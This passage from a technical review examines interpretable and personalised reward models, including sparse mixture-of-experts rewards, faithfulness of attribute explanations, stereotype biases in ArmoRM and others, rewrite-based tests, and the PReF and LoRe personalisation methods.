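The closest to a fair test is by Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who built ArmoRM.) Their backbone is GRM-Llama3.2-3B, an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters, which they keep frozen. On top of it they train K experts, each a linear layer that gives the answer one score, and a router, a small network that reads the prompt and decides how much each expert counts:

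$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,r_k(x,y)$$

The weights π_k(x) are positive and add up to 1. ArmoRM has a similar form, but its 19 experts learned from ratings that already had names. These experts learn only from preference pairs, and nobody tells them what to specialise in. Writing Δ_k for expert k's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\sigma(\Delta_k)$$

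where σ turns a gap into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Each expert makes its own prediction, and the router averages the predictions. This should encourage the experts to differ, but in practice the router gives them nearly equal weights on every prompt, and they end up judging answers in much the same way.

Wang, Mu and colleagues add three penalties to the loss. The first makes routing sparse by penalising the entropy of the router's weights on a prompt, divided by log K, where K is the number of experts. This value is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when one expert gets all the weight. With five experts, weights of 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 0.14.

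Sparse routing alone could send every prompt to the same expert. The second penalty therefore pushes the average weights over a batch of prompts towards equal use of all the experts.

The third penalty makes the experts distinct. For each pair of experts, it squares the correlation between their gaps Δ across a batch. Two experts that always favour the same answer by similar margins get the largest penalty.

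The main control is the same model without the penalties. Other controls are MiCRo, an earlier mixture-of-experts reward model that encourages even routing, and an ordinary single-score reward model on the same backbone.

### Experts on Reddit questions

The first test used SHP, the dataset of replies to Reddit posts, because the source forum gives each prompt a known topic. Wang, Mu and colleagues sorted 16 forums into four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction). They trained models with five experts on 36,000 pairs, without giving the models the categories. They then labelled each expert with the most common category among the prompts routed to it most strongly.

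Expert purity is the share of an expert's 50 most strongly routed test prompts that belong to its category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on the same category.

| | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Expert purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 70.7 | | | |
| Experts, no penalties | 72.9 | 0.996 | 60.8 | −0.4 |
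| MiCRo | 72.6 | 1.000 | 50.3 | 0.2 |
| Experts with penalties | 70.2 | 0.157 | 84.8 | 5.6 |

The penalties raise purity by 24 points and lower accuracy by 2.7 points. Academic prompts make up 41 per cent of the test set, so an expert labelled "academic" would have a purity of 41 per cent by chance. Only the penalised model had at least one expert for every category in all three runs.

The drop in accuracy is less certain than the gain in purity. The test set has only 1,497 pairs, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points. In a separate experiment with one random seed, the penalties lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, from 70.7 to 69.6, and raised purity from 74.4 to 85.6.

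That experiment also suggests that the loss of accuracy comes from the penalty for distinct experts. With only the penalties for sparse routing and balanced use, accuracy was 71.4, slightly higher than with none, but purity was only 43.2. Adding the penalty for distinct experts raised purity to 85.6 and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. Doubling the first two penalties lowered accuracy to 66.2 and purity to 54.8, so badly tuned penalties can reduce both.

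Wang, Mu and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy to imperfect routing, since the most accurate expert for a category often doesn't get the most weight. In the single-seed run, the expert that received half the routing weight on fiction prompts was also the most accurate on academic and professional ones. An ideal router would presumably use that expert more on academic and professional prompts, but then the expert's label would be wrong. They report that the loss is concentrated in those two categories, where accuracy is 7.1 and 4.4 points below the single-score model's. These figures need caution because the four category differences imply an overall loss of 4 points, but the same table gives 0.9.

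### The cost on other data

Wang, Mu and colleagues then trained models with 20 experts on 36,000 pairs from preference-700K, a large general collection. They repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, and with votes from LMArena.

| Data and backbone | Single score | No penalties | With penalties | Cost of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Llama 3B | 70.7 | 72.9 | 70.2 | 2.7 |
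| Preference-700K, Llama 3B | 83.5 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 1.0 |
| Preference-700K, Qwen 8B | 82.0 | 82.6 | 82.6 | −0.1 |
| LMArena, Llama 3B | 64.6 | 61.1 | 60.2 | 0.9 |

The penalties therefore lower accuracy by 0 to 2.7 points. The penalised model is slightly more accurate than an ordinary single-score model on preference-700K with both backbones, and slightly less accurate on SHP. On LMArena it is 4.3 points less accurate, but most of that gap comes from using several experts, not from the penalties.

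SARM reached 75.7 per cent on preference-700K and WIMHF 60.4. These apparently much larger losses in accuracy may not be due to interpretability alone, because neither model uses the same frozen backbone as the experts, and WIMHF also used its own split of the data.

These data have no forum labels, so a language model read the 20 prompts routed most strongly to each expert and described what they had in common, such as "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". A second language model judged which of 200 other prompts fitted each description, and its judgements correlated with the routing weights at 0.38, compared with 0.29 without the penalties. Five annotators also found the groups of prompts more coherent with the penalties, but the improvement in their ratings of the descriptions wasn't statistically significant.

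Specialisation rose from 0.1 to 15.1 points. This score compares each expert with the others, so it rises when an expert improves but also when the others get worse. Since the penalised model is no more accurate overall, much of the increase probably reflects experts that do badly outside their own area.

### Steering by hand

If an expert's label is right, giving that expert more weight should change the model's preferences in a predictable way. Wang, Mu and colleagues tested this on RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal), a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two criteria that favour different answers. One answer might be clearer and the other more creative.

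They trained models with ten experts on prompts that stated the criterion, then removed the criterion at test time and set the routing weights by hand. For each of 17 attributes, they chose the expert whose most strongly routed examples most often contained that attribute. They gave that expert a weight of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and shrank the other weights to fit.

When the chosen expert had full weight, the penalised model corrected more than 60 per cent of the pairs it got wrong without that expert. An expert that guessed would correct half of those pairs, but it would also make the model wrong on half of the pairs it had got right. Wang, Mu and colleagues report that the chosen expert introduced few such errors. Averaged over all four weights, the penalised model corrected 4.2 points more than the strongest alternative. Experts picked at random from the penalised model also changed many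 preferences, so part of the effect comes from having experts that disagree, and choosing them by their labels adds to it.

### Adapting to a reversed preference

The largest reported benefit is in adaptation. Wang, Mu and colleagues froze the experts in the models trained on preference-700K and retrained only the router on 50 RPR examples for one attribute. Their method, Hedge, shifts weight towards the experts that predict those examples best. The table gives average accuracy over seven attributes.

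| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with penalties | 46.3 | 72.1 | 25.8 |
| SARM | 48.8 | 64.1 | 15.3 |
| Experts, no penalties | 43.9 | 53.5 | 9.6 |
| HyRe | 43.5 | 49.5 | 6.0 |
| ArmoRM | 42.2 | 42.9 | 0.6 |

The penalised experts gained about 14 points from five examples, and the improvement levelled off at around 100 examples. With the Qwen backbone, they gained 36.1 points, against 21.5 without the penalties. With models trained on LMArena, the difference was smaller (21.8 against 16.4), and HyRe, an ensemble of 20 reward models that adapts the weight of each model, finished slightly ahead of both.

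The starting scores are below 50 per cent because the test reverses ordinary preferences. The single-score model picks the right answer 86 per cent of the time when the criterion is factual accuracy, but only 30 per cent for humour and 19 per cent for creativity. Reversing its choices for the five attributes on which it scores below 50 per cent would raise its average to 72.6 per cent, slightly better than the adapted experts. This assumes knowing which attributes to reverse, but 50 examples would usually be enough to tell. With the Qwen backbone, the adapted experts score higher than this shortcut, at 80.2 per cent compared with 75.3 per cent.

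This helps explain why the penalties matter so much here. Routing weights can't be negative, so a router can reverse a preference only if some expert already scores responses differently from the majority. Experts trained without the penalties mostly score responses alike, so reweighting them can't produce a preference for jokes. The penalty that encourages experts to be distinct provides the differing scores that the router needs.

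Wang, Mu and colleagues conclude that the same structure makes experts readable and easier to recombine. The results fit equally well with the idea that variety helps recombination and readability merely accompanies it. SARM gained more than the unpenalised experts, even though the descriptions of its features fitted much worse (a correlation of 0.09 against 0.29). Luo and colleagues' random directions, which had no meaning, also adapted well from a few examples. A control with varied but unreadable experts would help to separate the two explanations.

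Work on steering language models gives another reason for doubt. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders and found only a weak link (a rank correlation of 0.30) between how interpretable their features were and how well those features steered a model. Among the features that steered best, the link disappeared.

ArmoRM's accuracy, averaged over three sets of examples, didn't change to two decimal places on five of the seven attributes. The adaptation method seems to have barely changed ArmoRM's weights, so the result is weak evidence that hand-annotated attributes adapt badly. ArmoRM also has no attribute for humour or storytelling, so even a well-tuned router would have had few relevant attributes to use.

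### Simulated users and a trained policy

Real users rarely want the opposite of what most people want. PersonalLLM, a dataset for testing personalisation, comes closer to real users with simulated users whose tastes are mixtures of ten existing reward models. Wang, Mu and colleagues sampled five of these simulated users, adapted the router to each with 50 examples and tested whether it could tell the user's favourite response from the least favourite.

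The penalised experts improved from 91.6 to 94.1 per cent, while those without penalties fell from 93.5 to 92.7. The best and worst responses are easy to tell apart, which left little room for improvement. HyRe reached 93.7 after adaptation, but with 200 test examples, its 0.4-point difference from the penalised experts means very little. The penalised experts also started below the unpenalised ones, so some of their gain made up for a worse start.

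An accurate reward model can still train a policy poorly, so Wang, Mu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train small Llama policies on reward models adapted to creativity or scientific rigour. A language model compared each policy's answers to 200 prompts with those of a policy trained on the unadapted reward model. The adapted policy won 53.0 per cent of the comparisons and lost 45.5 per cent on creativity, and won 52.0 per cent and lost 44.5 per cent on rigour.

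Both differences are in the right direction, but each is only about as large as its standard error. The adapted policies also won by almost the same margins on general quality (52.5 to 45.5 and 52.5 to 45.0). The wins may therefore reflect slightly better answers overall instead of more creative or more rigorous ones.

### The cost of explaining judgements of answers

The router's only input is the prompt, so a label based on routing weights describes which prompts an expert handles, but not which answers it scores highly. An expert labelled "Asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" could reward correct proofs or neat formatting. The labels are even harder to use after the router is adapted. When Wang, Mu and colleagues adapted it to factual accuracy, the expert for summarising a text gained the most weight. They consider this a plausible match, but a user who asked for accuracy would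 learn little from it.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) apply the penalties to each expert's contribution to the gap between the two answers' scores. They then describe each expert from the pairs where its contribution is largest. The descriptions now often concern answers, such as "Correction of false premises rather than accepting them".

This kind of interpretability reduces accuracy further. Averaged over five runs, accuracy with the new penalties was 83.6 per cent on preference-700K and 68.6 per cent on Reddit data, compared with 84.4 and 70.4 per cent with the original penalties. These losses of 0.9 and 1.8 points are in addition to any loss from the original penalties. However, the model with the original penalties scored 0.6 points higher on preference-700K than in the first study, so differences of this size can easily arise from the training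 setup.

In these measurements, using experts that people can label by the topic of the prompt thus lowers accuracy by at most about 3 points, and using experts described by how they judge answers lowers it by about 1 to 2 points more. Nearly the same researchers produced all of these figures, mostly with one frozen backbone that had learned human preferences before they added any experts. A backbone without that training might lose more accuracy. The figures also don't cover models that use a list of attributes chosen in advance, where the loss depends on how much of what people like the list leaves out.

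## Whether the explanation matches the decision

People can find an explanation convincing even if it is unrelated to how the model reached its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. If a developer trains a separate component on explanations that people wrote, and uses it to justify a model's decisions, the justifications will sound sensible, but nothing in the training ties them to the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

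Some of the evidence for readable reward models concerns only plausibility, such as the outside researchers' ratings of how clear WIMHF's descriptions were.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires any test of faithfulness to be one that an explanation can fail. It cites explanation methods whose output stays the same when the model's weights are replaced with random ones, so they explain nothing about the model. It also treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, so a check should measure how faithful an explanation is.

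An explanation such as "A won because it is more correct" is accurate only if the detector labelled "correctness" measures correctness, its weight reflects how much correctness influenced the decision, and the list of attributes includes everything that moved the score.

### What a detector measures

A poor attribute detector can hide a real preference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares the attributes people call important with the AI responses they rate highly. People who considered an attribute important gave relatively higher ratings to the models that other participants perceived as strong on it. The coefficient for this relationship was 0.85 when the study measured the attribute by other people's perceptions, and 0.00 when it used proxies calculated from the text. An auditor who had only the text proxies might conclude that people don't reward what they claim to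 value.

The perceptions also showed a halo effect, as models that people perceived as strong on one attribute tended to look strong on all seven. With this common impression of quality removed, the part specific to each attribute still predicted ratings, with a coefficient of 0.29. A detector for one attribute should track this specific part, but it can look accurate even if it tracks only the common impression.

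Prompted detectors also show a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examines essay scores from 12 language models that rated several traits separately. After statistical adjustment for overall essay quality, the remaining halo correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. However, the same human raters had halo correlations between 0 and 0.26 under one calibration and between 0.36 and 0.59 under another, so only figures calculated the same way are comparable.

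### Weights that fit equally well

Even with perfect detectors, the data may not determine the weights. Suppose that whenever one answer in a preference pair scores higher on length, it also scores higher on detail by the same amount. If an answer scores 0.3 higher on both, a model with weights of 2 on length and 0 on detail gives it a lead of 0.6, as do models with weights of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. The three models make the same predictions on every pair, and they will have the same held-out accuracy as long as the test data follow the same pattern.

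They differ when an answer doesn't follow the pattern. The table compares a short, detailed answer (0.2 for length and 0.9 for detail) with an ordinary one (0.5 for both).

| Weights on length and detail | Apparent explanation | Score of short, detailed answer | Score of ordinary answer | Probability that the short one wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | People like length | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
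| 0 and 2 | People like detail | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 1 and 1 | People like both | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.52 |

Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the original data equally well, including 5 on length and −3 on detail, which would suggest that people dislike detail. Collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't narrow the options, so the weights depend on the fitting method. A penalty on the squares of the weights favours 1 and 1, because the squares add up to 2 instead of 4. A penalty on their absolute sizes, like the one Calderon and colleagues used, doesn't distinguish between the three models in the table.

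Real attributes rarely match this closely, but the problem shrinks only gradually as the correlation falls. In a linear regression on two attributes with a correlation of 0.95, the standard error of each weight is about 3.2 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. With errors that large, a weight can easily change sign from one sample to another.

Each explanation in the table is faithful to its own model, since the model with weights of 2 and 0 does reward length. But the weights do not establish what the annotators wanted. To learn that, a developer needs pairs in which the longer response is not also the more detailed one.

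### Contribution in place of routing weight

Mixture-of-experts reward models have a similar ambiguity. If two experts give the same score as each other on every answer, the router can split their combined weight between them in any way without changing the final score. Like PrefPalette's attention weights, routing weights also don't show which answers score well.

Wang, Mu and colleagues designed Contribution-Contrast, the follow-up to their sparse mixture of experts, to address this. For expert k and a pair of answers A and B, they calculate

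$$c_k=\pi_k(x)\,\big|\,r_k(x,A)-r_k(x,B)\,\big|$$

where π_k(x) is the routing weight and r_k is the expert's score. An expert with a routing weight of 0.8 whose scores for A and B differ by 0.1 contributes 0.08. One with a weight of 0.2 and a difference of 2 contributes 0.4, so it has five times the effect with a quarter of the weight. A language model then describes each expert from the ten pairs with its largest contributions.

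Wang, Mu and colleagues tested whether such pairs represent an expert's part in the decisions, using the top 1 to 10 per cent of pairs for each expert. They measured how often the expert preferred the same answer as the full model, and how often removing the expert flipped the model's choice. The table gives both rates as percentages and includes the two designs based on sparse autoencoders, with features in place of experts.

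| | Agreement, Reddit | Flips, Reddit | Agreement, preference-700K | Flips, preference-700K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 68.3 | 1.4 | 64.4 | 0.7 |
| WIMHF | 62.6 | 8.9 | 59.7 | 7.2 |
| Routing weight | 61.6 | 2.2 | 87.9 | 0.6 |
| Contribution | 92.9 | 7.2 | 97.4 | 1.3 |

The difference between 92.9 and 61.6 per cent overstates the benefit of choosing pairs by contribution, because the two figures come from models trained with different penalties. When Wang, Mu and colleagues applied both methods to the same model, agreement was 93.4 per cent for contribution and 77.9 per cent for routing weight, so about half of the original difference came from training. On that model, pairs chosen by routing weight flipped slightly more often (8.3 per cent against 7.9).

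High agreement is also partly built into the method. The full model's lead is the sum of the experts' signed contributions, so an expert with an unusually large contribution will usually be on the winning side. Without penalties, agreement reached 99.8 per cent, but only because the experts had become nearly identical. Removing one of them flipped just 0.02 per cent of the decisions.

### What a low flip rate means

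Removing an expert flips a decision only if that expert contributed more than the winning answer's whole lead. Suppose answer A leads by 1.0, of which one expert contributes 0.4. Without that expert, A still wins by 0.6, although the probability that A is preferred falls from 0.73 to 0.65.

A flip rate of 7.2 or 1.3 per cent shows that very few decisions depend on a single expert, even among the pairs where that expert contributes most. An explanation that names one expert as the reason for a decision will therefore usually be wrong, if "the reason" means that the other answer would have won without that expert. The low flip rates don't show that the experts have little influence. An expert can change the lead without flipping the decision, so the change in the lead would be a more informative measure.

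The flip rate also varies erratically with the number of experts. On Reddit data, it was 6.6 per cent with 5 experts, 0.06 with 10, 7.9 with 20, 0.5 with 30 and 3.1 with 50. With a different backbone and 20 experts, it was 7.9 per cent, lower than the 9.7 per cent for the model interpreted by routing weight.

The descriptions add another source of error. A language model judged which answer in unseen pairs fitted each description better, and its judgements correlated with the contributions at 0.42 on Reddit and 0.36 on preference-700K. Three of the 20 experts on preference-700K received the same description, "Exact adherence to output-format constraints", so a user who lowered the weight of one might see little change. Other descriptions could help an auditor, since one expert apparently rewards "Broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers or instruction following", which few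 developers would want. Wang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't show that a description captures an expert uniquely or completely.

### Inside ArmoRM

ArmoRM adds up named attributes, but it calculates all of them from one internal representation. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining that calculation and compares ArmoRM with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a single-score model of the same size. Each model has 32 layers, and each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other parts of the text, and a feed-forward network, which processes it. The outputs of these components add up to the final representation, so a score that depends linearly on that representation can be split exactly into each component's contribution.

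Nadaf then used patching to test whether the components with the largest contributions have the most influence. Patching replaces a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected one and records the change in the score. Across the 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and influence averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, so components with larger contributions did not tend to have more influence. On one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward network contributed 5.6 points but had almost no effect when patched, while patching the first feed-forward network changed the score by 30 points.

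These averages rest on only three preference pairs per model. Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy, since other parts of the model can compensate for a change to a late component but everything after an early component depends on it. That can't explain the result for the last network, because only a rescaling step and the scoring layer follow it. Perhaps the last network adds about the same amount to both answers, as warmth did in the worked example at the start, or perhaps the swap misaligned answers of different lengths. In either case, contributions that add up to exactly the right total can still mislead a reader about which parts matter.

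The comparison does show some internal structure that fits ArmoRM's design. In Skywork, the ten components that contribute most are almost the same whether the pairs test helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1 between the sets. In ArmoRM the overlaps are 0.43 to 0.67, so it relies on different components for different kinds of judgement.

Nadaf also looked for directions in the representation that correspond to six concepts, such as confidence and verbosity, by comparing the models' activity on contrasting texts (the directions can vary with the model that wrote the texts). All six align more closely with Skywork's scoring direction (cosines of 0.25 to 0.34) than with ArmoRM's (largest cosine 0.08). Moving the representation along a concept's direction changes ArmoRM's score by only about 1 per cent as much as Skywork's, mostly because the two models' scores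 are on different scales. A one-unit step towards helpfulness moves Skywork's score by 13 per cent of its usual gap between two answers in the helpfulness pairs, and ArmoRM's by 10 per cent of its own.

By default, the library represents ArmoRM as the plain average of its 19 attribute directions and leaves out the gating network. These figures therefore probably describe an equally weighted version of ArmoRM, not the one people use.

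### Biases that no attribute names

A reward model can prefer stereotypes even when its list of attributes looks harmless. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested ArmoRM and four single-score reward models on two datasets. StereoSet gives a sentence about a person and two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. WinoGender contains sentences about people in various occupations, in versions that differ only in gendered words such as "he" and "she". The table converts the results to percentages of pairs, where 50 means no overall preference.

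| Model | Prefers stereotype: gender | Profession | Race | Religion | All StereoSet | Prefers "she" to "he" (WinoGender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 60.8 | 46.4 | 46.2 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| Skywork 8B | 63.6 | 57.8 | 42.8 | 39.7 | 50.9 | 26.7 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 62.8 | 60.7 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 52.5 | 46.7 |
| InternLM2 7B | 52.1 | 47.7 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 60.4 |
| Eurus-RM 7B | 64.1 | 60.3 | 49.9 | 42.3 | 55.3 | 64.6 |

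ArmoRM has the most balanced result of the five on WinoGender and the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet. The two datasets measure different things, since a model can treat "he" and "she" equally on average and still prefer sentences in which people fit gender stereotypes. The WinoGender result also depends on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an instruction to complete the sentence, ArmoRM preferred the female version in only 41 per cent of pairs. A similar change to the StereoSet prompts did not remove its preference for gender stereotypes.

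ArmoRM's attribute list would not have revealed this preference. None of its 19 attributes concerns gender or stereotypes, so any effect on the score has to come through other attributes, such as "helpfulness" or "coherence". An explanation of a single pair might attribute the stereotypical sentence's higher score to coherence, which would look reasonable. The safety attribute is no substitute, because such a broad attribute can cover some harms better than others. On a separate safety dataset, ArmoRM scored the safe response higher in 90.5 per cent of pairs about information hazards, such as privacy breaches, but in only 76.4 per cent of those about discrimination.

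Once a test has found the bias, an auditor could average each attribute's contribution over the 242 gender pairs to see which detectors favour the stereotypes, which isn't possible with a single unexplained score. Even if "avoids stereotypes" were added to the list of attributes, an auditor who checked only its average could miss the problem. Skywork's overall figure of 50.9 per cent, for example, looks neutral because its preference for gender and occupational stereotypes cancels out its preference against racial and religious ones.

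Other biases are just as unlikely to appear on a list of attributes. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and overconfidence. They also found two kinds of bias that someone listing what makes an answer good would hardly think to include, one towards the styles of particular language models and the other related to the order of answers.

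### Rewriting answers to test detectors and weights

An attribute explanation should first pass a controlled rewrite test, in which a language model changes one attribute of an answer and leaves the rest alone. If the rewrite makes the answer less correct, the correctness score should fall and the readability score should stay roughly the same. The rewriter should also be a different model from the one that produced the detector's training texts. PrefPalette used the same model for both when testing its detectors.

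Rewriting a text to change one attribute usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed this with film reviews and the reward model that serves as ArmoRM's backbone. They added typing errors only to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and one review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

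Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. GPT-4o changes the review to begin with a consonant, then changes that version back to begin with a vowel. Both rewritten versions are free of typing errors, and both score −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is zero. In general, for an answer y that has the attribute, the estimate averages

$$r\big(\text{rewrite of rewrite, with attribute}\big)-r\big(\text{rewrite, without attribute}\big)$$

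Reber and colleagues prove that this method's estimate is correct on average if the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and affect the score separately from the attribute. A rewriter that adds padding whenever it makes an answer more helpful would violate the first condition. When they applied the method to several leading reward models, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller than those found by comparing unedited answers. Some of the apparent bias towards length may therefore come from other differences between long and short answers.

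The same rewrites can test whether an attribute's contribution matches its influence. Suppose correctness has a weight of 3, and correcting one error raises an answer's total score by 0.6. If the correctness detector rises by 0.2, its contribution accounts for the whole change. If it rises by only 0.05, it accounts for 0.15, and the other 0.45 comes from other attributes. The explanation then assigns most of the improvement to the wrong attributes.

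A stricter test edits both the winning and the losing answer. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to suggest why a reward model preferred one answer to another. A second model then adds the suggested behaviour to the losing answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removes it from the winning answer, which should lower that one's. Requiring both score changes guards against a rewriter that improves every answer it edits, because such a rewriter would tend to raise the winning answer's score too.

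Across three reward models, 38 to 48 per cent of explanations from the best versions of He and colleagues' explainer passed in both directions. The figure was 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o without special training, and 19 to 23 per cent for a method that chose from a predefined list of attributes. The trained explainer had an advantage because they had trained it on feedback from this kind of test, yet most of its explanations still failed. The low result for the predefined list is a reason for caution about broad attribute names.

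### Searching for what the list leaves out

Testing the listed attributes can't reveal an influence that nobody listed, so an audit also needs an open search. He and colleagues ran their explainer on 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, kept the suggestions that passed the rewriting test and grouped them. They identified six questionable preferences:

- padding
- formal, prestigious wording
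- repeating the user's own details
- adding related topics nobody asked about
- decisive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

ArmoRM's list covers the first of these through verbosity but has no attribute for the others.

They then trained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer showed one of these behaviours. Its score on a test of resistance to such tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the biases added only 2.5 points. But on a second bias test, the targeted data raised the score by 5.5 points and the ordinary data by 1.1, which is better evidence that the search had found real biases.

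*UNMASK* (2026) searches preference data for surface features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers. Without a list of known biases, it found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted the preferred answer in RewardBench 2's safety section. In the section on following precise instructions, none of its 95 candidate features passed. The data may contain no such cue, or the cue may be of a kind the search couldn't express.

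## Whether attribute weights can describe one person

An explanation can accurately describe how a reward model reached its decision and still be wrong about the person the model serves. A set of attribute weights should count as someone's preference profile only if it predicts their choices better than both the average person's weights and a stranger's weights do. Most research on this question uses reward factorisation, which estimates a person's weights from a few of their choices.

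### Shared rewards and personal weights

A separate reward model for each person would need a lot of data. In simulations by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, such a model needed more than 500 comparisons from one user to reach its full performance. Reward factorisation assumes instead that all users share a few base rewards and differ only in how they weight them:

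$$r_u(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{u,j}\,\varphi_j(x,y)$$

Here φ_j(x,y) is the score that base reward j gives to answer y, and λ_{u,j} is user u's weight on that score. With eight base rewards, only eight weights need to be estimated for each new user. If one base reward measures formality, Ana might have a weight of 1 on it and Ben a weight of −1. When two answers differ only in formality, by 2 units, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that Ana will choose the more formal one with probability 0.88 and Ben with probability 0.12.

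Describing a person with attribute weights assumes that a few dimensions capture most of what people disagree about. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports a small set of preferences that generalises across topics, and compares them to a few standard faces that can be mixed to approximate most others. But a short list of dimensions can describe a whole dataset well even if no individual has stable weights on them.

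### How PReF learns a person's weights

PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, starts from a table of which answer each user chose, with a row for each user and a column for each preference pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table by the product of two smaller ones, gives a first guess at the users' weights and the base rewards. A small language model learns to produce the base rewards from the text, and training then adjusts both the model and the users' weights to fit the recorded choices. Results varied much more from run to run without the decomposition as a starting point.

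For a new user, PReF keeps the base rewards fixed and fits only the weights, by logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. It also chooses which questions to ask. Writing Δφ for the difference in base rewards between two answers, PReF looks for the pair with the largest uncertainty:

$$U=\sqrt{\Delta\varphi^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta\varphi},\qquad H=\sum_{s}p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta\varphi_s\Delta\varphi_s^{\top}+\beta I$$

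The sum runs over the questions the user has already answered, p_s is the model's predicted probability for question s, and β comes from the penalty. H measures how much the earlier questions revealed about each base reward. If a user has answered four questions about formality and none about length, each pair of answers differed by 1 unit, and each predicted probability was 0.5, then H is 4 × 0.25 + β for formality and only β for length. With β at 0.1, another question about formality has an uncertainty of 0.95 and one about length has 3.16. The next question is therefore about length, and PReF generates two answers that differ in it. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

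When training ends, the base rewards have no names and are not unique. Doubling a base reward and halving everyone's weight on it changes no prediction, and neither does mixing several base rewards and adjusting the weights to match. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore name the principal components of the base rewards. They show GPT-4 the answers that score highest and lowest on each component and ask what property separates them. The labels include "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely match attributes the team had used to create the data. They report no test of the labels on fresh answers like the one Movva and colleagues ran for WIMHF.

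### Role-played users and 28 volunteers

The training data came from choices GPT-4o made while playing 84 simulated users. Each user had two traits from seven pairs of opposites, such as verbose or concise and polite or rude. PReF's answers beat unpersonalised ones 77 per cent of the time after five choices from a new simulated user, and 85 per cent of the time after 20.

Shenfeld and colleagues also test PReF on PRISM, whose conversations come from real people. PReF needs several users to judge the same pair of answers, but PRISM has one annotator per prompt, so GPT-4o again made the choices, playing each participant from their profile. After five choices, PReF's win rate was 76.7 per cent, compared with 61.9 per cent for answers written with the system prompts that participants had composed for themselves. A language model judged both, so the result shows that PReF can learn how GPT-4o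 plays a person, which may differ from what that person likes.

The study with real people had 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers in science or engineering at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 choices from which PReF learned their weights, then 15 more to test the result. In the test, PReF generated many revisions of GPT-4o's answer in different styles and picked the one that best fit the volunteer's weights. Volunteers preferred it to the original answer 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57.4 to 76.6.

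This is good evidence that the whole procedure improved on GPT-4o's default answers for these volunteers. It is weaker evidence that personal weights helped, because nobody compared the chosen revision with one picked for the average volunteer or for a different volunteer. If most of the group liked a more engaging style, revisions picked with a single set of weights for everyone could have won just as often.

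### How LoRe differs

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factorisation with a simpler basis. Like ArmoRM, it applies one linear layer to a frozen reward model's internal representation, but the layer outputs base rewards learned from people's choices instead of attributes learned from ratings. Because the base rewards are computed from the text itself, users need not have judged the same pairs.

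LoRe also requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so with only one base reward, every user would rank all answers the same way. To represent Ana and Ben, LoRe needs one base reward for formality and another for informality, while PReF needs only one.

The table shows accuracy on unseen pairs, averaged over users who were part of the training and new users.

| Data | Users | One reward for everyone | LoRe |
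|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 2,000 simulated | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 2,000 simulated | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Reddit summaries | 40 real | 60.0 | 65.6 |
| PRISM | 1,286 real | 62.5 | 71.0 |

The most striking result was on PRISM, where accuracy for new users rose from 61.0 to 71.0 per cent, although LoRe had an average of fewer than four pairs per user.

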